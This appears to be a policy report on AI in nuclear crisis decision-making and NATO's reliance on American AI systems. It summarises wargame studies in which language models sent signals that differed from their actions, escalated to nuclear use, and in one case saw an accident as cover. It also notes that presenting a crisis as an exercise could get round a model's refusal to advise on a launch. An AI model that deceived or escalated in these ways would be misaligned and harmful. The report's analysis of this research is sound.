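In each turn, the model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read descriptions of the actions but did not see the scores the game assigned them.

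In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That figure may slightly overstate how many games included an actual strike, because two of the higher levels are threats. The games reached full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game had a rule for accidents. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two cases as deliberate choices, but he corrects this in the main text.

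Under the accident rule, each action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three rungs further up the escalation ladder than the model had chosen. At 10%, ten such actions would give a leader about a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had one knew it was accidental. Claude observed that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and a government might exploit a real loss of control in the same way.

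Nuclear threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached the level of nuclear use in every game. Claude, which had won all six of its games against other models without deadlines, lost four of six with them, partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to stay cautious. Payne suggests that training had taught GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure could overcome, but he can't test this without access to OpenAI's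 training methods.

The rules explain part of the violence. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a big enough lead ended the game, so a side that held back usually lost territory. The scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and no people played the same games for comparison.

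### Two other tests in 2026

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions and found much more restraint. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising, added sentences that increased the pressure, and asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

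Models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model gave nuclear answers 8.3 percentage points more often when the question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike.

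The multiple-choice format may have forced some of the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it for 19% of the escalation questions, often to combine two of the listed options or attach conditions to one.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that models showed far less restraint in a game where retaliation was impossible. They advised a nuclear power in the last of ten rounds against a state without nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory. Five of the nine models launched in most runs even when their side was already winning easily.

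Language made a large difference to the Claude models and one Gemini model. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another test, where Claude's side was already winning, Touchent kept the question in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93% to 37%. The wording of the test also mattered, since the model had launched in only 40% of its English runs when it wasn't told which language to reason in.

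### Would a model give the same advice in a real crisis?

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the design.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Lead a state through a crisis of many turns | Answer one multiple-choice question | Make the final move of a game |
| **Opponent's reply** | Another model moved at the same time | None | None possible |
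| **Reward for escalating** | Territory | None | Certain victory |
| **GPT-5.2 and nuclear use** | Reached that level in 64% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers | 93% to 100% of runs |

These percentages measure different things, but they vary too much for any one of them to describe a fixed tendency. A study will find more escalation when escalating leads to a win than when the answer has no consequences.

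A model may also respond differently to a game than to a request for advice. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that launches in a game might refuse to advise a staff in a real crisis, but an officer could get around the refusal by describing the crisis as an exercise.

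Human wargames have a similar weakness, because players know that nobody will die. Even so, Reddie and Goldblum's experimental wargames, which Kunertova cites, suggest that people are more reluctant to cross the nuclear threshold than Payne's models were. Players substituted low-yield nuclear weapons for more powerful ones, but having the low-yield weapons did not seem to make nuclear use more likely. Researchers would have to give people and models the same scenarios to compare them properly, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. They also note that experts may disagree sharply among themselves.

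The simulations are therefore weak evidence that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. There is stronger evidence that a model's advice can change with the wording, the language, the deadline or a second attempt. An officer who asks only once won't see this variation. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers and five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them receives that suggestion. The officers may then discuss an option that none of them would otherwise have raised.

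Variation in a model's answers matters less if the staff knows about it. Officers who compare the answers they received will see that they differ, but a commander who is given only one may take it for a firm judgement. The system in use will also have its own instructions, documents and tools, so an armed force would need to test that system with its own officers, under time pressure, before relying on it.

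### A drone attack in the Baltic

Kunertova's March 2026 study for the Atlantic Council, done in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, looked at how people would respond to an attack that used AI. Kunertova reviewed public documents and interviewed experts to identify trends in military AI and ways of attacking it. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the conclusions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington. Finally, Kunertova developed scenarios based on whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

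In the workshop's main exercise, AI-enabled drones attacked the Baltic region in numbers meant to overwhelm its defences. The participants had seven possible responses and ranked them by how escalatory they seemed:

- **First responses:** diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, often together.
- **Second group:** conventional strikes, cyber attacks, and lasers or microwave weapons.
- **Slower measure:** economic sanctions, which participants did not consider an immediate response.
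- **Last and most escalatory:** a nuclear explosion used for its electromagnetic pulse.

They agreed that the Alliance could not accept a nuclear pulse over its own territory, even to stop the drones. They worried that using one would be out of proportion to the attack, make strategic nuclear use more likely, break the taboo on nuclear weapons, encourage other states to acquire such weapons and set a precedent.

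Kunertova's central finding is that the use of AI did not itself set the threshold for escalation. Participants cared about what the drones hit, how much damage they did and whether anyone died. They considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones. If 100 drones destroy an empty radar station, the response should be much the same whether software or pilots guided them, but stronger if ten drones hit a barracks. AI's speed, autonomy and opacity still make inadvertent escalation more likely, because they make it harder to work out what happened, who did it and whether they meant to.

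Workshop participants ranked an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion as the most escalatory response, even though it might kill few people directly. Analysts distinguish effects-based thresholds, which depend on the damage, from means-based ones, which depend on the kind of weapon. Participants' answers about the nuclear pulse were largely means-based, unlike their answers about AI, which were effects-based.

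The study doesn't report how many people took part, and it describes the ranking sometimes as a list of preferred responses and sometimes as a measure of escalation. These can differ, since sanctions might provoke little escalation and still be a poor way to stop drones. The participants also knew from the start that they faced a drone attack. A real crisis might begin with a failed radar and an unexplained explosion, and AI would confuse decision-makers most in that kind of situation.

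### How different doctrines change the meaning of a move

Nuclear thresholds also depend on what each government says its nuclear weapons are for. Suppose that, after a border incident, NATO sends AI-directed drones and new targeting software to the Baltic states. Allied planners would see this as conventional deterrence by denial that does not threaten Russia's survival.

Moscow might see the drones, which the Alliance intends to stop tanks, as preparation for the kind of attack covered by Russia's nuclear doctrine. The 2024 doctrine puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and space, explicitly including drones, among the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. Kunertova thinks this seems to lower the threshold for nuclear use, and connects it with Russia's greater reliance on shorter-range nuclear weapons after its conventional losses in Ukraine.

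A state's nuclear doctrine affects which uses of AI it finds most threatening. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which is safe only if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Beijing might therefore worry less about a drone swarm than about satellites and software that could find its mobile missiles. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so even software that only helped Indian tanks advance faster could bring it closer to using nuclear weapons.

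In the earlier example, fortifying the border deterred an attacker that felt safe, but not one that saw a one-in-ten chance of being attacked itself. An adversary whose doctrine treats the Alliance's drones as preparation for an attack could have the same fear. An ally that assumed the adversary saw the drones the same way it did would expect the deployment to deter an attack, when it could provoke one.

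A headquarters might ask a language model how Moscow or Beijing would react. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of the difference may reflect real doctrine. In one sample, a quarter of the answers for China referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But Jensen and colleagues can't tell how much of the variation comes from sound strategy and how much from the models' training. They asked every question in English, and Touchent's results suggest that the answers could change in another language.

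The sharpest disagreement could arise over the nuclear electromagnetic pulse. According to Kunertova, some experts inside and outside Russia class it as electronic or information warfare, outside the usual rules for nuclear weapons. A commander who used one against AI-guided drones might believe he was answering an electronic threat with an electronic weapon. The Alliance would see it as the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments could explain such differences to each other in peacetime without revealing anything about their software, though a rival might suspect a bluff.

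## Which parts of AI power does NATO control?

A government that relies on AI owned by others can't assure a rival that the AI will be available in a war. If NATO sent AI-directed drones to the Baltic states, they would probably depend on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Private companies would own much of the software, and member governments would own most of the radar data it analysed. An adversary would therefore consider both whether NATO's AI works and whether NATO would still have it on the day of an attack.

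NATO's common bodies own little of the data, hardware and software behind AI power. These bodies include the North Atlantic Council, in which all 32 governments must agree, and Allied Command Operations, which plans and directs operations from its headquarters in Belgium, known as SHAPE. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs shared networks. Member states own nearly all the forces and most of the military data, and decide what to buy for their own troops. Private firms own most of the chips, data centres, models and software. A Polish contract with an American firm gives NATO no rights over the software, and an NCIA contract doesn't oblige France to use what the agency has bought.

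### Who owns each layer

| Layer | Who owns it | What NATO's common bodies decide | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Private firms: American companies design most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan | Which equipment to buy for their own networks | The US government, through export controls |
| **Data centres** | Mostly private firms; defence ministries own some secure sites | Where their own systems run | The owner or the host government |
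| **Frontier models** | Private firms, mostly American | Which models their own staff may use | The developer or the US government |
| **Cloud services** | Private firms, mostly American | Their own contracts and security requirements | The provider or the US government |
| **Command software** | Palantir, Systematic and other suppliers; some governments own national systems | What NATO headquarters use | The supplier, or a government through export rules |
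| **Military data** | Mostly member states; satellite companies own commercial images | How allies share it inside NATO systems | The state or company that collected it |
| **Standards** | Member states jointly, for NATO formats; a government or company, for its own software | Common formats and procedures, if the members agree | Whoever maintains the software behind them |
| **Rules of use** | Each government, for its own forces; firms, in their contracts | Shared principles, and rules for NATO operations | Any government, for its own forces; any firm that changes its terms |

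NATO's common bodies are ordinary customers for chips, data centres and frontier models. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the United States and China have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everywhere else. Since China is a rival, the allies depend on the United States for nearly all their access to the most capable models.

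Owners can withdraw some parts of AI power much faster than others. An export ban stops the next delivery of chips, but the chips already in a Dutch data centre keep working. Software installed on NATO's own servers may run for months without updates, but it will become less secure. If a headquarters uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can end its access in minutes. A cut-off in the first hour of a war would therefore most disrupt access to remotely hosted models, cloud services and shared intelligence.

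Members keep control of their own data. In Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, spoke of sharing data "while respecting national sovereignty". In the earlier example of three radars, an ally that withheld its data would lower the estimated chance of a drone from 93% to 74%, and nobody would report a drone.

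NATO's common bodies have some data programmes of their own. For Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space, NCIA supplies the digital infrastructure, combines the data and builds the screens that users see, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*. In November 2026, NATO and the US Space Force launched a marketplace for buying commercial space data and services faster (NATO, 2026). The marketplace should widen the choice of suppliers, but the companies will still own the satellites.

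Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future capabilities, tests new technology and helps shape common approaches. JATEC's *Building Operational Advantage* describes its role as giving nations evidence for their own investment choices. A common format can make two countries' equipment work together only if both buy equipment that uses it.

Control over a standard can also depend on who maintains the software. The United States offers allies its Government Reference Architecture, which lets drones from different manufacturers run on a common foundation. It is nominally open source, but ECFR reports that the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution. European manufacturers said they could not see the source code of substantial parts of it, so their governments could not check everything it does or adapt it freely. This evidence comes from interviews at only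 two companies, which may have commercial reasons to dislike an American standard. US arms-export rules (ITAR) also cover some elements and could limit sales of European drones built around them.

### What the leaders promised in Ankara

NATO's heads of state and government addressed the ownership problem only indirectly in *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, adopted in July 2026. "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models," they wrote, in the English text quoted by Interfax-Ukraine.

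The leaders said they were developing the cloud but adopting the models, which suggests that companies will build the models and NATO or its members will buy them. "Interoperable" could describe one shared cloud or several national clouds that exchange data. "Transatlantic" implies that North America will take part but leaves open whether an American firm will run the system. The sentence doesn't specify an owner, supplier, budget or date. A summit declaration is a political promise, so each government still has to find the money and change its own systems.

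The leaders put the cloud and AI models in a passage about keeping a combat advantage, separate from their list of the forces that deter. This fits Lonergan's view that AI enables military capabilities but is not one itself.

The same declaration says that European allies and Canada are taking more responsibility for the Alliance's defence. If they rely on American command software, a European general could have enough soldiers and guns and still need American consent to use the system that coordinates them. ECFR recommends that all participating governments be able to read the source code, and that an independent multinational authority certify and distribute the software. Its model is Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt and none controls. The declaration's wording is compatible with that arrangement, but also with buying everything from one American company.

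### Maven and its rivals

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for NATO's operational headquarters. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, one of the fastest in NATO's history. Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) that neither side disclosed the price, and that the deal came during disputes over American tariffs and Ukraine.

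Maven combines data from across the Alliance, monitors Russian troop movements and finds gaps in the defence. It can recommend moving units and, in a war, help choose targets. According to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, it can reduce many hours of work to a few minutes. NATO announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, about 15 months after the purchase.

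NATO decides who in its headquarters may use Maven and for which tasks, but Palantir developed, delivered and implemented it, according to Joint Warfare Centre (2025). Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, said that a visitor to SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on every screen, and that NATO would use the system to build its common picture and choose its targets in a war with Russia. Mosley was promoting his company's product, but no NATO statement suggests that SHAPE treats Maven as an experiment.

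Member states disagree about relying on Palantir. Forsal, citing The Times, reports that France and Germany have long been wary of depending on the company for command systems, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted its products. NATO's announcement in the summer did not name the company, which The Times thought was deliberate. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed its own contract for Maven, which it will call Saturn. Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) gives the defence minister's figure of about $300 million over five years. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) also reports the purchase. Poland's contract is separate from NATO's, so one could end without the other, unless Palantir or the US government cut off both.

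NATO also has suppliers of command software other than Palantir. Under a 2024 contract, the German subsidiary of the Danish company Systematic provides SitaWare Headquarters, which lets land forces share information in real time. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* dates the start of the software's initial operation to June 2025. If Maven failed or Palantir withdrew it, NATO would still have some means of commanding land forces, but could not replace everything Maven does. Palantir is also seeking the contract for software to run NATO's planned missile-defence network, which would make NATO rely on one company for more functions.

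### Cloud services and OpenAI's models

NATO also buys cloud services from American firms. In November 2025 Google Cloud announced a contract with NCIA to supply NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland with a cloud that has no connection to the public internet. The data stays on equipment Google can't reach remotely, so Google could not switch the service off from California. NATO would still need Google for new versions and security fixes.

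UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* names OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET as NATO's partners in cyber defence. The first three are American and ESET is Slovak. NATO's annual spending on cyber defence has risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because AI could shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack from years to hours or minutes.

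Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* reported early talks about using OpenAI's models on NATO's unclassified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the talks covered all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him. A cybersecurity partnership was announced on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI gives NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models that look for flaws in software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs.

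OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. This figure measures how much text the models processed, not how many software flaws they found. Better evidence of how well the models find flaws comes from a review of 27 software projects by two European Union cyber bodies, which used models from OpenAI and others. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. Few of the flaws they checked were therefore false alarms, but the result does not show how many flaws the models missed.

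Losing these models would hurt NATO less suddenly than losing Maven in a battle. If OpenAI ended the service, the flaws that NCIA had already repaired would stay repaired, whereas a headquarters that lost its targeting software would have to do without it for the next target. NCIA also has some freedom to change supplier. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes NCIA's director general, Dylan Browne, as saying that experience with the models would help NATO to "evaluate competing solutions". But if the competitors are also American, changing supplier would protect NATO from OpenAI's decisions but not from Washington's.

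### When Washington limited access

Britain and France jointly developed the Storm Shadow cruise missile, which France calls SCALP. When they gave it to Ukraine, Kyiv could not at first use it against targets inside Russia's internationally recognised territory. The planning software and data that guide the missile fell under American arms-export rules, so Washington had to approve such use. Britain and France therefore did not fully control how Ukraine could use their own missiles, even though they were willing to supply them.

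Ukraine is not a NATO member, and Washington might treat an ally under attack more generously. The case still matters for allies because the restriction came with the software and data, regardless of who owned the weapon. A European government that buys drones built around American software could face the same problem in an operation the United States opposes.

In March 2025, the month NCIA completed its purchase of Maven, Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine altogether for about a week. The pause followed President Volodymyr Zelensky's public quarrel with President Donald Trump in the Oval Office and had nothing to do with how Ukraine had used the intelligence. Licence conditions can't protect a customer against a political dispute of that kind.

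The events of October 2026 are harder to judge. On 12 October Russian missiles hit Kyiv before any air-raid alert, and Zelensky said that Ukraine had received none of the usual warning from its partners. Washington had reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil facilities. *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* (Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska) reports a third strike in a week without the usual warning, and suspicion in Kyiv that the Americans were intermittently restricting the information. Trump and a senior Pentagon official denied any change.

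American and Ukrainian sources in Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026) also said that Washington had not decided to stop sharing. The satellites that detect launches by their heat are very reliable, but thick, high cloud or a technical fault can make them miss one. The American explanation was that nobody had seen the launch, which one Ukrainian official called a weak excuse. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, treat the suspension as a fact, but this evidence does not establish it.

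A customer may not be able to tell a deliberate cut-off from a breakdown. If Kyiv at first saw a 10% chance that Washington was withholding warnings, and the satellites would miss 5% of attacks by accident, one missed warning would raise Kyiv's estimate to about 69%. Three missed warnings in a week would raise it above 99% if accidental misses were independent, but it would stay at about 69% if a single fault lasting all week could explain all three. A government could use that doubt to pressure an ally, because the ally would hesitate to accuse it.

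Washington has also restricted access to frontier models. In early June 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and barred foreign nationals and governments from using them, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. At the same time, the White House limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American companies. Officials feared that someone could use such models for destructive attacks, a reasonable fear given what AISI found when it tested them. The controls also applied to allies. Germany and other European countries had been seeking access to Mythos since April, when only a few countries, including Britain, could test it.

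The restrictions had loosened, or at least allowed exceptions, by the eve of the Ankara summit. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, including EU members, but does not explain what had changed in the rules. The report is a news summary, not an official text, so the exact scope of the controls remains uncertain. Even a restriction of a few weeks would matter in a fast cyber contest, because a model that finds ten flaws a day in government networks would have found 300 by the time an ally that waits 30 days gets access.

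The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* finds that controls on chips are similarly unpredictable. American officials seem to disagree about whether export controls serve national security, revenue or industrial policy, and European leaders worry that a deal between Washington and Beijing could change any of the rules. The paper warns of a drift into "managed interdependence", in which the stronger side bargains case by case.

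### How a possible cut-off weakens deterrence

The allies' software deters an attacker less if the attacker doubts that they will keep access to it. In the running example, the software deters only if the attacker puts the attack's chance of success below 0.5. An attacker that is 80% sure that the software works, and certain that the allies will keep it, lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.44. If it also sees a 40% chance that the allies would lose access, its estimate rises to 0.504, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The software deters this attacker only if it puts the chance of lost access below 37.5%.

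Better software raises that limit. If the attacker were certain the software worked, it would hold back until the chance of a cut-off reached 50%. But a better model doesn't remove the political doubt, and buying more licences from the same company doesn't reduce it.

An attacker can also gain by encouraging this doubt. It could offer Washington a trade deal that a dispute with Europe would make more likely, or spread stories that the allies have already lost access. Without breaking into any NATO network, the Russian government could conclude from the quarrel over missile warnings for Kyiv that American support can be irregular.

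### When a company sets the limit

Companies can restrict their customers, including the Pentagon, for reasons of their own. Google was the first contractor for Project Maven, the American programme that began in 2017 and led to Maven Smart System. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Palantir later took over much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army awarded a five-year, $480 million contract for the system.

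A similar dispute arose between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. According to Techzine, Anthropic decided that the Pentagon's requirements included too few "guardrails" on the use of its models, and OpenAI soon emerged as an alternative. Even the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from one supplier, though it could find another.

The Pentagon still had access to frontier models after Anthropic's refusal because several American companies build them. NATO headquarters could probably switch suppliers too, but staff would need time to connect the new model to their data, test it and learn its mistakes. If that took three months, a dispute that began a week before a war would leave headquarters without a replacement for the whole crisis, though in peacetime it would only be a nuisance. A company that published its usage limits years in advance would give its military customers time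 to prepare.

A company's limits can also suit some allies. A European government that wants human approval for every strike might prefer a supplier that insists on it, even if the Pentagon does not. But that government would be relying on a contract it did not write, and a new chief executive or a larger customer could change the terms.

The October 2026 dispute also involved a company, SpaceX. Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reports that several officials accused it of restricting Starshield, the military version of its Starlink satellite service, without notice. Ukrainian units said drones and vehicles lost their connection above about 160 km/h, which particularly affected interceptor drones. Trump said he had not ordered any limit on Ukraine's access to Starshield. If both accounts are true, SpaceX acted on its own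 or on somebody else's instructions, and a Ukrainian protest to the White House might not have reached the person who made the decision.

### American and European rules

Until recently, American leadership also kept the Alliance's approach to military AI unified. NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out principles for responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to trace how a system reached its result. Washington promoted similar norms around the world. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, says Europeans assumed that the United States would stay within this consensus and that the American AI-enabled weapons they bought would continue to comply with it.

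The second Trump administration changed course because of competition with China. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI and for the protection of models from Chinese influence, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security, Washington prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans do not treat speed as an end in itself and want AI that is safe, transparent and accountable. The two sides also differ over arms control.

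NATO's principles don't settle the disagreement, because each government applies them to its own forces. If an American update to a shared command system let software pass a target to an artillery battery without a second officer's approval, American troops could start using it that day. A German or Dutch unit might have to switch that function off, and a joint operation would then have two procedures for the same target. If the supplier offered only the faster version, European governments would have to choose between relaxing their rules and doing without the update.

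The divergence from the American approach may be narrower in practice than in policy documents. NATO still insists on human control over its AI systems, and OpenAI has committed to NATO's principles in its work with NCIA. But European governments that use Maven to find targets also value speed. A war would probably push them towards the American approach, just as war made Ukraine's forces more willing to take risks. If governments wait until then to choose, their officers will have to learn the new rules in combat.

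Europeans also disagree among themselves. The International Centre for Defence and Security says European allies use military AI unevenly, and the Atlantic Council finds no clear, unified EU position on China. The Atlantic Council considers a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now, but sees better prospects where interests are closer, such as on older kinds of chips.

### The case for shared American systems

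The allies may still have been right to buy Maven, because the alternative for most of them was software that could not exchange data with their neighbours. If each of the 32 members ran its own system and connected it separately to every other, they would need 496 connections, compared with 32 for one shared system. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, argues that AI applied to only one system cannot give commanders the whole picture.

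A common standard for separate systems would also cut the number of connections to 32, so the lower number is a reason to share but not specifically a reason for American ownership. The American option was quicker because Maven already existed and American commands were using it heavily. NATO had it in full operation within 15 months. AFCEA reports that Maven now has full security accreditation on classified networks, which lets NATO use it for exercises and real missions. ECFR warns against dependence but concedes that no other ally has digitally integrated its forces on the same scale as the United States, and that a parallel European system would be expensive.

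Suppose that Maven lowers an attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points now, with a 30% risk that the allies lose it, while a European system would lower it by 15 points with no such risk but take five years to build. Allowing for that risk, Maven lowers the attacker's chance by 14 points on average, slightly less than the European system would once built. An ally that expects a Russian attack in two years should buy Maven, and one planning for the 2040s has good reason to pay for an alternative as well. Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus, has more reason than Portugal to worry about the next two years.

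Shared systems could also make American promises more credible, because American officers run the Maven task force, American troops in Europe use the same picture of the battlefield as their allies, and American firms earn money from the contracts. In the running example, an attacker that put its chance of success at 0.504 would be just willing to attack. If the shared system raised the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 25% to 26%, its expected cost would rise from 5 to 5.2 and it would hold back. Even a small effect on American resolve could make up for some doubt about access.

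The American troops stationed in West Berlin as a trip wire bound the United States more firmly than software can. Washington could not have withdrawn them without the world noticing, whereas a government can suspend a software licence without anyone dying. American commands have Maven under their own contracts, so Washington could also cut off NATO's version without its own forces losing access. The tie would be stronger if American troops in Europe depended on the same system for warnings and targets, because cutting it off would endanger them.

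An attacker could also wait until the tie broke. The 26% estimate of retaliation might average two cases. In the first, which has a 60% chance, Washington stands by its allies and retaliates 40% of the time. In the second, which has a 40% chance, it stands aside, leaving a 5% chance that anyone else retaliates. The attack isn't worthwhile while the attacker doesn't know which case it faces. If Washington then publicly cuts off the software during a quarrel, the attacker learns that the software is gone and that retaliation is now unlikely. Its chance of success returns to 0.6, and it expects to gain 6 and lose 1. Depending on a shared system is therefore most dangerous when its withdrawal would reveal that the American promise had gone too.

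Fix and Fiott describe a middle course in which Europeans take the main responsibility for conventional defence while the United States keeps its nuclear guarantee. They think this would preserve the most continuity, and that a separate European defence union would better suit a more complete American withdrawal. Software makes the middle course harder, because armies use Maven most in conventional defence. Europeans could supply all the troops and still be unable to fight at full speed without the cooperation of Palantir, an American company. The two sides could reduce that risk by agreeing in peacetime that NATO may keep running the software during a dispute, on its own servers and with its own trained staff. The agreement would be more credible to an adversary if NATO had already run Maven for a month without Palantir's help.

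## What can allies do without a frontier model of their own?

A contract that let NATO keep running Maven during a dispute with Washington would protect software already on NATO's servers, but not access to American frontier models. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States. This is a problem of extended deterrence. In effect, Washington promises to help defend its allies by not cutting off their software. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing either that Washington will keep this promise or that the allies could fight without the software.

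### Two American promises

Doubts about access to software resemble older doubts about the American nuclear guarantee, because in both cases Washington decides and an adversary has to guess what it will do.

The United States can keep a promise to share software more easily than it can keep its nuclear guarantee. Honouring the nuclear guarantee could lead to the destruction of American cities, whereas the United States gives up almost nothing by letting an ally use a targeting system. Software also keeps running unless somebody stops it, while the nuclear guarantee requires a president to act. Allies may therefore find the software promise easier to believe in the first days of a war with Russia.

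The United States could break a promise to give allies access to its AI models more easily than a promise to keep troops and bombs in Europe. Other governments would notice if the troops and bombs left, but an official can quietly weaken a software service in peacetime by delaying updates or withholding the newest model. Allies can guard against this by testing the service regularly. Suppose they use the same 500 images each time, each showing one vehicle. If the model found 90% of the vehicles in January and only 80% in June, it would have missed 50 more, too many to be chance.

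Allies can also rehearse losing access to American software, which they can't do with the nuclear guarantee. An army can turn off its American systems for a week and see how it copes.

American policy gives Europeans more reason to try. ELIAMEP, a Greek think tank, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2025 and Under Secretary Elbridge Colby in February 2026 told Europe to take primary responsibility for its conventional defence. The United States would still provide nuclear deterrence and some other capabilities.

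### How good does a fallback have to be?

In the earlier example, American software that would cut an attacker's chance of success, s, from 0.6 to 0.44 failed to deter, because the attacker saw a 40% chance of a cut-off and an attack pays when s is above 0.5. Suppose the allies also own a weaker system that would lower s by 0.08, half as much, and could switch to it at once. The attacker's estimate becomes

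0.6 − (0.6 × 0.16) − (0.4 × 0.08) = 0.472

and it holds back. It would now attack only if it put the chance of a cut-off above 75%, compared with 37.5% when the allies had no fallback. If the weaker system lowered s by more than 0.1, about five-eighths of the American system's effect, the attack would not pay even if a cut-off were certain. A fallback also makes the threat of a cut-off less useful for putting pressure on an ally.

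The allies have to switch to the fallback quickly. If switching takes three months, s returns to 0.6 during that time, and the attacker can choose to strike then. A fallback also doesn't restore the chance of retaliation. If a cut-off convinces the attacker that this chance has fallen from 25% to 5%, the attacker's expected cost falls from 5 to 1, and s would have to drop below 0.1 to deter it. No targeting software is likely to achieve that, so the allies would also need forces that could retaliate without American help.

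### Four courses

Allies could prepare for a cut-off in four ways:

- **AI latency:** keep the ability to build or deploy a good-enough model quickly.
- **A full European technology stack:** build everything from chips and data centres to models and applications.
- **Open standards:** agree on common command software and let a multinational authority look after the code.
- **Access guarantees:** obtain binding promises about the American systems they already use.

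*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) cites an estimate that the full stack would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The other entries in the table are rough judgements.

| | Cost | Time | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
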